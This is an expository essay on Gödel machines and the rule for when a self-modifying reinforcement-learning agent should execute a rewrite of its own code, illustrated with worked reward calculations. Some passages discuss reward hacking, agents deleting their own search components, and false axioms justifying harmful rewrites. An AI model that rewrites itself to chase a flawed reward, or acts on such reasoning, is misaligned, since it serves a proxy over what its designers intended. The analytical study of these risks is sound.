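# When should a reinforcement-learning agent rewrite itself? Comparing the expected reward of executing a self-rewrite with that of discarding it

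## Agents, rewards and changes to an agent's own program

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that learn from reward. Such a program, called an agent, acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most agents learn in a way that their programmers fixed in advance, but some can also change their own code, including the part that does the learning. Such an agent needs a rule for deciding which changes to make. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) stated an exact rule, under which the agent executes a proposed change only after proving that executing it brings higher expected reward than discarding it.

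The terms of that rule come from a simple model in which an agent and its environment take turns. At each time step the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a single number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, illustrates the cycle with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and whose battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. The environment includes everything that the agent cannot change at will, so it includes the robot's motors and the computation of the reward, even if that computation happens on a chip inside the robot.

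*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives definitions that still work when the agent can alter itself. A history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that takes any history and returns the next action. A belief takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for what the agent will observe next, including the reward. A utility function scores histories. In reinforcement learning, the score of a step is usually its reward, and the score of a history is the sum of its steps' scores.

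Later rewards usually count for less in that sum. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. One reason for discounting is that without it, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever and an agent that earns 2 both have infinite totals, so they can't be ranked. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 10 and 20. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives another reading, in which the agent assumes a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. The choice of γ matters for self-change because a rewrite may take time now and increase rewards only much later. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the fiftieth step adds at most about 0.05 to a total that can reach 10, so an improvement that takes fifty steps to increase rewards is worth almost nothing. Schmidhuber's formula has no discount factor and adds up the rewards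 from the present to the end of the machine's life.

Expected reward is the average total reward over possible futures, weighted by the probabilities that the agent assigns to them. The can-collecting robot illustrates this, with numbers chosen for the example. A search brings in two cans on average, or none if the battery runs flat. Searching on a high battery leaves it low half of the time. The robot believes that searching on a low battery runs it flat half of the time, after which the rescuers return the robot fully charged. Its current policy is to search whatever the battery level, and γ is 0.9.

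Let H be the expected discounted reward from a high battery and L the same from a low one. Searching on a low battery brings 2 or −3 with even odds, which averages −0.5, and leaves the robot equally likely to be low or high afterwards. So:

L = −0.5 + 0.9 × (½L + ½H)

H = 2 + 0.9 × (½H + ½L)

The solution is H = 8.75 and L = 6.25. A second policy searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one. Recharging earns nothing and takes one step, so the first equation becomes L = 0.9 × H, which gives H ≈ 13.8 and L ≈ 12.4. By the robot's own belief, recharging on a low battery is worth about twice as much as searching.

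### Ordinary learning and rewriting

An ordinary learning agent could switch from one habit to the other without changing its program. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the discounted reward that will follow. After every step, the agent moves the entry for the action it just took slightly towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state.

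Suppose the entry for searching on a low battery is 7 and the entry for recharging is 6.9. The robot searches, runs out of power, receives a reward of −3 and starts again on a full battery, where the best entry is 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is −3 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1. With a step size of 0.1, the entry for searching falls from 7 to 6.81. This is lower than the entry for recharging, so the robot recharges the next time its battery is low.

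In the textbook, a policy maps the current state to an action (or to probabilities of actions), so learning changes the agent's policy. Everitt and colleagues use the word for the map from whole histories to actions, which learning leaves unchanged. An agent that searched yesterday and recharges today is still running the same program. Given the same history from the start, that program would build the same table and choose the same action, random exploration aside. As Everitt and colleagues point out, Q-learning and its close relative SARSA therefore follow a single policy throughout, even though the table changes. This wider sense of "policy" is the one that matters for self-rewriting agents.

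*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) uses a notation that separates two layers of an agent. A learning rule takes the history and selects a state-to-action map, and the map selects the action. Ordinary learning changes the map but not the learning rule. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems in real use should keep learning, adopts the same two layers and contrasts them with the usual practice of stopping learning before deployment and using a fixed map from then on. A rewrite can change the learning rule itself. It might raise the step size to 0.5, replace the table with a neural network, switch learning off, or delete the part of the program that looks for further rewrites.

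Everitt and colleagues model this by having each action specify both what the agent does in the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that names its current policy leaves itself unchanged. Actions use names because the set of policies would have to be larger than itself if an action could pick any policy at all. A program's text can serve as its name. The model also applies to agents that were not given access to their own code. The researchers' examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own software, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

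A fair objection to drawing the line here is that whether an agent "changes its policy" depends partly on who is describing it. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) proved that one can describe any agent as switching among the members of some set of other policies, and that infinitely many such sets will work. Conversely, an agent that rewrites itself in response to its history is, seen from outside, one fixed map from histories to outward actions.

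The distinction therefore depends on how the program works, not on behaviour alone. An agent considering a rewrite is choosing, among other things, the rule that will govern its later actions, and it can choose badly. A Q-learner has no such choice because its table has no entry for ceasing to use Q-learning.

### Execute or discard

When an agent has a proposed rewrite, from whatever source, it can execute it or discard it. If it executes the rewrite, the new program chooses the actions from then on. If it discards the rewrite, its program stays as it is, including any part that searches for other rewrites. For the robot, the proposal might be a single line of code that makes it recharge when its battery is low. If no other rewrite will ever turn up, a robot with a low battery should execute this one, because the figures above give an expected reward of 12.4 for executing it and 6.25 for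 discarding it.

The agent has to use its current knowledge to forecast both the reward from executing a rewrite and the reward from discarding it. A chess program could play a thousand games under each version and count the wins, because every game starts from the same position. An agent with one continuous life cannot compare versions this way. Schmidhuber observes that in lifelong reinforcement learning, the value of a behaviour includes everything that follows from it, so fully testing one program would take the learner's whole life and leave no time to test another. Bowling and Elelimy conclude that one cannot even estimate an expected sum of rewards in the real world, because it never returns to an earlier state.

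That seems right about estimates from repeated trials, but an expected reward can also be computed from a belief, as in the two equations for the robot. The result is only as reliable as the belief, and it becomes easy to confuse three questions: which option has the higher expected reward under the agent's belief, which would actually earn more, and which the designer would want.

Executing the rewrite has the higher expected reward under the robot's belief. But suppose the battery is better than the robot believes, and searching on a low battery runs it flat only one time in ten. The policy of always searching is then worth about 15.7 from a low battery, while the recharging policy is still worth 12.4 because it never searches on a low battery. Executing the rewrite therefore lowers the robot's true expected reward by about 3.3, even though it was the correct decision given the robot's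 belief. The mistake also tends to persist, because a robot that always recharges in time never observes how long a low battery would have lasted. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses one symbol for the agent's belief and another for the correct belief.

Luck also affects the outcome. Even an agent with correct beliefs can calculate only the average reward to expect, and the reward it receives in its single lifetime may be higher or lower. Schmidhuber makes this point about experiments, which can have the higher expected utility even when their results later favour carrying on as before. A disappointing outcome is therefore weak evidence that the agent decided wrongly.

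The designer may also prefer behaviour that doesn't earn the most reward. The −3 for a rescue was somebody's guess at how bad a rescue is. If each rescue actually takes an employee away from work for an hour, the designer may prefer the robot that recharges, even with the better battery and even though that robot collects less reward. In that case, the robot wrongly expects more reward from executing the rewrite than from discarding it, but the designer still prefers that it execute the rewrite.

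Sutton and Barto's chapter warns about such gaps with the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may find ways to capture them at the cost of losing the game. Murphy discusses the problem as "reward hacking" and cites Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an agent that converts the whole world into a paperclip factory because its user forgot to forbid it. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its initial utility function, "tacitly assuming" that this function captures what its designers want. They could hardly avoid this, since the theory needs some way to score agents. But comparing the expected rewards of executing and discarding a rewrite cannot test the assumption, because the same reward function scores both options. A flaw in that function can therefore bias the result without being detected.

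Schmidhuber's rule addresses whether an agent believes that executing a self-rewrite will earn more reward than discarding it. An agent that follows the rule can still lose reward because its assumptions about the world are false, or earn a lot of reward that nobody wanted it to have.

### From measured reward to proof

The rule grew out of a long line of work on learners that change themselves. Schmidhuber (2017) lists this work and dates the first concrete proposal to a 1987 diploma thesis. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, introduced "incremental self-improvement", a scheme that encourages a reinforcement learner to improve the way it learns, and then to improve the way it makes those improvements. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997), in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, studied learners that can modify their own learning algorithm.

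Some earlier self-modifying learners changed their own programs first and evaluated the changes later. They periodically ran the success-story algorithm, which checked the history of rewards and undid any changes that had not been followed by a lasting rise in reward. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) also uses this algorithm. The Gödel machine, a program design from 2003, evaluates a rewrite before making it. It searches for proofs alongside its ordinary work and changes its own code only after proving, from axioms about its hardware, environment and rewards, that a particular rewrite is worth executing.

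## The test a Gödel machine applies to a rewrite

In a Gödel machine, a program called the solver interacts with the environment. It can be any existing learning method, such as Q-learning. The proof searcher runs alongside it on the same computer. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview with a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was then building such a machine. Steunebrink described a third part, a scheduler that divides computing time between the other two. The proof searcher can propose changes to all three parts, including itself.

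The computer's state, s, is a string of bits containing everything it stores at a given moment. This includes the program p, the latest input from the environment, the working memory and a clock. Env is the state of the environment. The machine runs for T steps, and T may be unknown in advance.

### What the machine has to prove

The value of a state is the total reward that the machine can expect from then on:

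u(s, Env) = Eμ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]  (1)

Here r(τ) is the reward at step τ, "time" is the current step, and Eμ is the expected value under the probabilities μ, which represent the machine's beliefs about its environment. The formula accounts for time spent thinking, because the machine might have earned more reward in those steps. Schmidhuber also allows other utility functions, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time.

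The upper end of the sum changed between versions of the theory. In the 2003 paper, Schmidhuber added up rewards as far as the expected end of life. Two years later, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* averaged the sum of rewards up to the actual end, T, as in the formula above. The difference matters when the machine is unsure how long it will live. Suppose it has an even chance of living 1 step or 99 steps, so its expected life is 50 steps. A reward of 10 at step 60 is left out if the sum stops at 50, but adds 5 to the average if the sum runs to T.

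Two variables connect this value to a decision. One, called switchprog, holds the proposed rewrite, which is itself a program and can overwrite any part of p when it runs. The other, called switchbit, is a single bit that starts at 0. Setting it to 1 means executing the rewrite. Before it does so, the machine must prove the target theorem, which compares two versions of its own state at a time t₁ in the near future:

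u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]  (2)

The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit replaced". The left side is the expected reward if switchbit is 1 at t₁ and the rewrite takes over. The right side is the expected reward if switchbit is 0 and the machine keeps running p, including its search for other rewrites. By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a rewrite that passes this test also beats waiting for a better one. The theorem depends on the right side including that continued search.

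The inequality is strict, so a rewrite that leaves expected reward unchanged fails the test. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, also offers a relaxed version that replaces ">" with "≥". A machine that uses this version rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not lower expected reward.

### From a proposed rewrite to a change of program

The proof searcher does not write proofs directly. It tests small programs called proof techniques, each of which writes a proof line by line. A proof technique can read any part of the machine's state, but it can affect the proof and the rewrite only through six special instructions:

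- get-axiom adds an axiom to the proof.
- apply-rule derives a new line from two earlier lines by a rule of logic.
- delete-theorem removes a line to free memory.
- set-switchprog copies a piece of the technique's working memory into switchprog, which makes that piece the proposed rewrite.
- state2theorem reads part of the machine's current state and adds the reading to the proof, with the time at which it was true.
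- check() tests whether the proof has reached its goal.

These instructions allow the machine to add only lines that follow from the axioms and the readings, so it doesn't need to check a finished proof separately. But if an axiom about the environment is false, the machine can produce a valid proof that a harmful rewrite is worth executing.

When a proof technique calls check(), the machine looks at the last line of the proof. If that line does not have the form of inequality (2), the search continues. If it does, a short built-in routine works out whether the machine can still set switchbit to 1 before the clock reaches t₁. If there is too little time, check() ends without executing the rewrite. Otherwise the machine sets switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁, and hands control to switchprog. No other instruction can set the bit or start the rewrite.

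The machine needs t₁ because its state changes while it reasons. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning usually assumes its data will stay unchanged until the reasoning is finished, and that this assumption fails when the data include the reasoner's own working state. A proof about the state at the start of the search would be out of date by the time it was complete, so the proof has to concern a future moment. Suppose t₁ is step 1,000,500 and the machine needs 60 steps to recognise the theorem and set the bit. The machine can act on a proof that is ready at step 1,000,000. If the proof is ready only at step 1,000,480, 20 steps remain, so the theorem is true but useless and the searcher has to prove a new one with a later t₁. Setting t₁ very far ahead doesn't solve this, because check() waits until t₁ before it hands over control.

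The answer can also change with t₁, because a later t₁ leaves less of the machine's life. The can-collecting robot illustrates this if its rewards count equally at every step. The robot believes that, in the long run, always searching earns an average of 0.75 per step and recharging on a low battery earns about 1.33. Suppose that switching to the recharging policy takes ten steps in which the robot earns nothing, that its battery is low and that no other rewrite will turn up. Executing the rewrite then brings more reward only if at least 23 steps of life remain.

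The machine can prove something about a future state without predicting all of it. In one method Schmidhuber describes, the proof technique first predicts the few relevant facts, for instance that at t₁ switchprog will still hold a certain string of bits and p will still be the original program, but makes no prediction about switchbit. It then proves that if those facts hold, so does inequality (2). Together the two results give the target theorem.

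Reading its present state can help a machine make such predictions, but it can't always do this reliably. Its instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, changes many times while a program tries to read it. So state2theorem first checks whether the memory it is about to read could change during the reading, and does nothing if it could. Even a successful reading takes time. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 produces a theorem about four bits of memory at step 7,775,555.

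Steunebrink took another approach in Sleight, a programming system for experiments with self-inspecting code. By default, Sleight interrupts a process while another process inspects it. It can interrupt between any two very small blocks of computation, or about 50 million times per second on an ordinary desktop computer. In 2013 Steunebrink considered this part of the engineering solved, but the Gödel machine was still unfinished.

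### The axioms

A proof about future reward needs premises about everything that affects it. Schmidhuber sorts these premises into six kinds:

- **Hardware axioms** describe how each operation of the computer changes its state. One example is that the instruction pointer moves on to the next address unless the program calls for a jump.
- **Reward axioms** specify which inputs count as reward or punishment, what actions and computations cost, and how these add up over a life.
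- **Environment axioms** restrict how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs. They can be as weak as the assumption that some unknown computable process produces the inputs, or as strong as a complete prediction of every input.
- **Uncertainty axioms** are the standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and statistics, along with rules for handling strings of bits.
- **Initial state axioms** record what the memory contained at step 1, including the original program.
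- **Utility axioms** state the overall goal, such as formula (1).

As an example of a reward axiom, suppose that only the environment can change bits 17 and 18 of the machine's memory. Schmidhuber writes R(t₁, t₂) for the total reward between two times and gives this axiom:

if bits 17 and 18 are both 1 at time t₂, then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3

This means that the machine earns a reward of 3 whenever that input arrives. The proof searcher needs this statement to prove that a change in the program would change the total reward, though the solver may never need it, since it can collect the reward without it.

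The initial state axioms can describe the whole program, including the axioms themselves, by the same technique that lets a program print its own text. The description doesn't have to be complete, since the machine can prove many facts about its behaviour without knowing every bit of its initial state.

Uncertainty does not rule out proof, because a theorem can be about probabilities. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a theorem that, whenever specific bits of memory and input have specific values, a particular input will arrive within the next 15,597 steps with a probability above 0.998. The designer still has to supply axioms from which such a probability follows.

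### How the machine searches for proofs

The simplest way to find a proof is to list all possible proofs from the shortest upwards, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's initial method, Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), instead searches through proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a very long proof. BIOPS gives each technique w a probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions, a technique with l instructions can have probability K⁻ˡ, which favours short techniques. The search proceeds in phases. In phase i, BIOPS runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, then undoes the technique's changes to working memory. For example, if the language has two instructions, a technique ten instructions long has a probability of 1/1,024. It first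 runs in phase 10, for a single step, and by phase 20 it can run for up to 1,024 steps.

No technique is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1 and running the techniques in phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total. Therefore, if some technique w can write the required proof in f steps, BIOPS will find the proof in at most a constant multiple of f/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, so BIOPS is optimal up to a constant factor.

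That standard ignores the size of the constant. For a technique of 100 two-way choices, 1/P(w) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A computer performing a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years to complete that many. Schmidhuber points out that formula (1), unlike the standard by which BIOPS is optimal, counts every step. The machine can therefore replace BIOPS with something faster once it has proved that doing so brings more reward. This is an advantage over a fixed searcher, but BIOPS must find the first such proof at its own speed. Schmidhuber ends the 2005 paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

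### Proving which option is better without computing either

To establish inequality (2), the machine has to prove only that executing the rewrite yields a higher expected reward over its remaining life than discarding it. It can do this by proving a positive lower bound on the difference, without computing either expected reward.

Schmidhuber's first example is a rewrite that makes a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. Suppose the subroutine takes 1,000 steps per run and installing the faster version takes 5,000. The new version saves 500 steps per run, so it makes up for the installation steps after ten runs and yields a net saving after that. If the machine can prove that the subroutine will run thousands of times in its remaining lifetime, it can prove that the rewrite saves time, regardless of what else happens.

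Schmidhuber suggests that such a rewrite "may be easy to prove" worthwhile. But inequality (2) compares reward, not time, so the proof must show that the solver can use the saved steps to earn more reward. If the search gets faster but never finds anything else useful, the two sides are equal at best and the strict inequality fails. The proof must also rule out that the unchanged program would have done better in some other way.

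As a second example, imagine an environment in which the machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever over and over. Its solver is AIXI(t,l), a general-purpose agent that Marcus Hutter designed. Before it takes its first action, AIXI(t,l) examines all proofs up to some length L, which takes on the order of L × 2ᴸ steps. Even for L = 50, that is roughly 5.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, or almost two years at a billion steps per second. The machine earns nothing during this delay, so the delay counts in formula (1), although analyses that ignore constants treat it as negligible because it happens only once.

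Suppose each press of the lever earns 1, N steps of life remain, and a rewrite would let the machine start pressing in c steps. Executing the rewrite then earns N − c. If the machine discards it and can't start pressing for at least d steps, it earns at most N − d. Executing is better whenever c is smaller than d, provided that the machine lives longer than c steps. The proof doesn't depend on N, so the machine can decide correctly without knowing how long it will live.

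A small rewrite is often easier to justify than a complete one. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now and work out the route on the way. This example uses the relaxed test, so the agent only has to show that leaving at once is no worse than the alternative.

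The proofs are short in these cases because the axioms already contain the crucial facts. The designer of the lever environment has specified that the lever gives reward, and the hungry agent's axioms include the shops' closing time. An agent that had to discover such facts would first need axioms that let it draw conclusions from its observations. Even then, it could not find proofs for some worthwhile rewrites.

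### Changing one bit by hand

The real switchbit has only one value at time t₁. If the computer is deterministic, its earlier states and inputs have already fixed that value, so one side of inequality (2) concerns a state that will never occur. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the bit may be predetermined and uses ⊕ to denote replacing its true value. The meaning of expected reward in such an impossible state is less obvious.

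*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes this as a problem for any deterministic decision procedure that is part of a deterministic world. The procedure will select exactly one action, but to evaluate its options it has to work out what would happen if it selected another. One standard answer is a causal intervention. The reasoner draws a diagram of causes and effects, cuts the links between the action and its causes, sets the action to the value being considered, and works out the consequences. The ⊕ operation similarly sets a single bit, switchbit, to 0 or 1, regardless of how it got its value, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

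The hardware axioms describe how the computer moves from any state to the next, including states it would never reach on its own, so what happens next is well defined. Similarly, if a chess player moves a knight to a different square on an analysis board, the rules still determine which moves are possible, even if no legal game could lead to the new position.

The alternative, reasoning with ordinary "if" statements, has a problem because, in formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (cousin_it, 2010), a forum post, describes a deterministic agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes action A, the result is U", and then takes the action with the highest proved result. If the agent could prove that it will not take action A, it could also prove that taking A leads to any result at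 all. The post argues that a consistent agent of this design avoids this problem when it reasons about itself, because it would respond to such a proof by taking A.

The method is less reliable when it evaluates another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always chooses Low, although High would bring 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Since the program provably never chooses Medium, a proof search can establish that choosing Medium would bring 3. If the search checks Medium before High, it returns Medium as the best option. Inequality (2) avoids this fallacy because neither side has a false premise. Each side is the value of formula (1) for a particular state, which the machine works out by moving forward from that state.

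Replacing one bit matters only if the machine reads the bit afterwards. By t₁, a machine that has passed the test has already set switchbit to 1 and is waiting inside check() for the clock to move on. In Schmidhuber's description, the handover to switchprog simply follows the wait. Taken literally, this means that changing the bit back to 0 at t₁ would not stop the handover, so both sides of (2) would lead to the same rewrite and have the same value. A designer can fix this with one more instruction, which reads switchbit after the wait and hands over control only if the bit is still 1. The meaning of "discard" therefore depends on details of the code around the bit.

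A deeper difficulty is that Env(t₁) is the same on both sides of the inequality, so anything in the environment that depends on how the machine decides, such as a copy of the machine or a prediction of its choice, stays fixed while the bit changes. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game between two identical agents. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Suppose both agents are Gödel machines that currently cooperate, and each considers a rewrite that would make it defect. With the other machine's behaviour held fixed, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does, so each machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. Both execute it, and each earns 1 instead of 2.

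Decision theorists disagree about whether this is an error. Many hold that defecting is rational even against an exact copy, since neither agent's choice causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein instead think an agent should ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain answer everywhere it runs, though they know of no satisfactory formal method for doing this. For a robot alone in an office, with no copies and nobody predicting its choices, the two views lead to the same decision.

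## What discarding a rewrite means

A machine that discards a rewrite keeps searching, so it may later execute a different rewrite, or even the same one. The right side of inequality (2) therefore counts the reward from the present policy only until the next rewrite, and after that the reward from the policies that replace it. Schmidhuber writes that the utility of leaving p alone "implicitly evaluates" every rewrite that the unmodified program might find later.

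A simpler baseline is to keep the present policy for the rest of the machine's life. People usually have this baseline in mind when they ask whether a new version of a program is better than the old one. It worked for the can-collecting robot because no other rewrite would ever become available. If other rewrites might become available, the two baselines can lead to opposite decisions.

### An example with 100 steps left

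Suppose a machine will run for 100 more steps and its present policy earns 1 per step. Its searcher has just found a rewrite, A, that would earn 1.5 per step. Another 10 steps of searching have an even chance of producing a better rewrite, B, that earns 2 per step. If the search fails, A is still available. Switching takes no time, and the searcher will find no other rewrites.

Suppose first that A overwrites the whole program, including the searcher. Executing it brings 100 × 1.5 = 150. The frozen policy would bring only 100, so by the simple baseline the machine should execute A. But discarding A and searching on brings

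10 × 1 + 90 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5) = 167.5

so the machine should wait. Now suppose that A replaces only the solver and leaves the searcher running. The machine then earns 1.5 instead of 1 during the 10 steps of searching, and executing A brings 15 + 157.5 = 172.5.

| Option | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Keep the present policy for good | 100 |
| Execute A, ending the search | 150 |
| Discard A and keep searching | 167.5 |
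| Execute A and keep searching | 172.5 |

For the version of A that ends the search, the better choice depends on the chance of finding B and the time left. If the chance of finding B is q, discarding A has an expected reward of 145 + 45q, so executing A is better when q is below one in nine. If q is one half but only N steps remain, the expected reward is 1.75N − 7.5 for discarding A and 1.5N for executing it, so executing A is better when fewer than 30 steps remain.

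For the version of A that keeps the search going, the odds make no difference. The search produces the same result at the same time whether the machine executes or discards A, and executing A adds 0.5 for each of the 10 steps before then. This version is also easier to justify, because the machine has to prove only that the search will go equally well either way, whereas to justify ending the search it has to prove a limit on what its own searcher would achieve.

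Schmidhuber expects that in many cases a machine will keep searching for proofs and will only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs. But in an environment like the one with the lever, the machine may delete its searcher because searching only takes up time.

The frozen baseline can also cause the opposite error. If a designer counts later discoveries in the expected reward of executing a rewrite but not in that of discarding it, almost any rewrite that keeps the search going will pass. A rewrite that cut present earnings to 0.5 per step would bring 5 + 157.5 = 162.5, far above the frozen baseline of 100 but below the 167.5 from discarding it. If the designer counts later discoveries on neither side, a rewrite that only improves the search can never pass. One of the simplest self-improvements on Schmidhuber's list changes how the machine divides its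 time between solver and searcher. Giving the searcher more time may well lower what the present policy earns, and the benefit comes entirely from later rewrites.

The frozen baseline is still attractive in practice, because one can measure how well two fixed programs perform. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with statistical evidence that a proposed program improves on the current one. With high probability, utility then never falls from one version to the next, provided the utility function is fixed. The sequence could still stop at 1.5 per step when 2 was within reach. That is unlikely to matter much if a separate process generates the proposals and continues regardless of which version is in use. It matters more when each version generates the proposals for the next, which is a reason to judge a program partly by its descendants.

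The forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping programs "underspecified". This is true of his baseline, the right side of the inequality, which has no definite value until the designer decides how the search works. In the example, A stays available after the machine discards it. If the searcher instead never returned to a discarded proposal, a failed search would leave the machine with its old policy, and the expected reward of discarding A would be 10 + 90 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 145. The machine should then execute A even if doing so ends the search.

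### The global optimality theorem

A Gödel machine executes the first rewrite that passes its test, without drawing up a list of rivals. This looks greedy, like a climber who stops on the first hill. Schmidhuber's answer is the global optimality theorem, Theorem 4.1 in the 2009 paper. It has four premises:

- The machine has a utility function that its designer can state formally. The sum of rewards in formula (1) is one example.
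- The axioms are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them.
- The program p contains a particular proof searcher, which will keep running if the machine discards the rewrite.
- That searcher has found a proof of the target theorem for the rewrite in question.

The conclusion is that executing this rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another.

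In Schmidhuber's short proof, the machine can either execute the rewrite or keep searching, and searching includes every rewrite that the searcher might produce later, even if there are infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were at least as good as executing the current rewrite, inequality (2) would be false, and he argues that the machine could not have proved it, provided that the axioms are consistent.

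That last step requires the axioms to be true, not just consistent, because consistent axioms can prove a false inequality. An axiom that a disconnected lever gives a reward of 1 per press contradicts nothing else in the system, yet the machine could use it to prove that it should press the lever for the rest of its lifetime. Consistency ensures only that the machine can't also prove the opposite. Defining "utility" as expected reward under the machine's own beliefs partly solves the problem, since what is optimal then depends on what the machine believes about the lever, even if it is mistaken. But a false axiom about the hardware could still lead to a rewrite that is bad even by those beliefs.

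If the axioms are true, the theorem nearly restates the target theorem. It is strong because Schmidhuber's comparison already includes all the alternatives on its right-hand side. The phrase "globally optimal" can suggest a stronger result. Schmidhuber writes more exactly in *The New AI* that none of the alternatives is "worth waiting for".

The first rewrite need not be the best program the machine will ever find. In the example, when A leaves the search running, the machine should execute A now even though it has an even chance of replacing A with B only 10 steps later. Schmidhuber writes that the machine can prove a rewrite worth executing only if it can prove that its searcher isn't likely to find a better one soon enough. That is true of rewrites that end or hamper the search, but not of A when it leaves the search running.

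The result also depends on the searcher. If the search needed 40 steps instead of 10, waiting for its result would yield 40 + 60 × 1.75 = 145, and the version of A that ends the search would be better, with 150. A machine with a slow searcher therefore accepts a smaller improvement than a machine with a fast one, and both choices are optimal under the theorem. A rewrite that the searcher would never reach doesn't affect the comparison, however good it is.

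The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite. Schmidhuber says that whether it ever proves a target theorem depends on the environment and the utility function. A machine that never proves one runs its initial solver for life, with less computing time than the solver would have had on its own. Schmidhuber argues that if no provably good rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That is a fair point about proofs, but people often adopt changes on weaker evidence, such as a successful trial. A Gödel machine may do so only if its axioms allow it to turn that evidence into a proof about expected reward.

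### What happens in a tie

When the two expected rewards are equal, the strict test rejects the rewrite and the relaxed test, which uses "≥", allows it. Schmidhuber notes that a similar optimality theorem holds for the relaxed test, with the weaker conclusion that executing the rewrite is at least as good as waiting for another.

Exact ties are rare if the machine earns reward at every step, because even a short delay then reduces its total reward. In the example, each step without A loses 0.5. Ties are more likely when the reward depends on a deadline. If the hungry agent's shops close at 8:30 and the walk takes ten minutes, it will eat tonight whether it leaves at 8:00 or at 8:10. If it is certain to make the same rewrite in time after discarding it at 8:00, then executing and discarding have the same value, and the rewrite fails the strict test. The rewrite passes only once further delay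 might make the agent miss dinner, and by then the agent may have too little time to find the proof. Under the relaxed test, it can leave at 8:00.

The drawback of the relaxed test is that the machine may make pointless changes. If two programs are equally good and switching between them doesn't reduce the reward, the machine can keep switching back and forth. It may also delete its searcher once it has proved that further searching would bring nothing, even if running the searcher doesn't reduce the reward. Under the strict test, the machine would keep the searcher, which could still be useful if the machine was wrong to calculate that deleting it is harmless.

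### One test for every level of self-improvement

Schmidhuber claims that the levels of self-improvement collapse into one in a Gödel machine, so they don't each need their own standard of success. The first level acts, the second improves how the first acts, the third improves how the second makes its improvements, and so on. He reasons that they collapse because any proof of a target theorem also shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects.

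The reason is that both sides of inequality (2) count all reward up to the end of the machine's life, so a change at any level matters only if it eventually affects that total. Take the version of A that ends the search, so that the machine is waiting to see whether B turns up. A new rewrite, C, leaves the policy alone but makes the searcher twice as fast, so the search takes 5 steps instead of 10. Suppose that installing C takes two steps without reward. Executing C then brings 5 + 93 × 1.75 = 167.75, slightly more than the 167.5 from discarding it. If the installation took three steps, C would bring only 166 and the machine should discard it. The machine needs no separate measure of how good a searcher is. It could use the same calculation to judge an improvement to the way it looks for faster searchers, though that improvement would affect reward less directly.

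The proof establishes that executing the rewrite gives a higher total once the machine has taken all later rewrites into account. "Good for all later rewrites" is too strong if it means that each of them benefits. With 20 steps left, the version of A that ends the search has an expected reward of 30, against 27.5 for discarding it, so it passes the test even though it prevents every later rewrite.

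Schmidhuber gives a similar answer to readers who ask what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. The machine executes the first rewrite only if it has proved that doing so is worthwhile given everything that follows, including any damage that later rewrites would do. This one proof has to cover both the behaviour of a program that isn't running yet and the rewrites that program will accept. Using a single criterion simplifies the design, but it doesn't make the proof easier to find.

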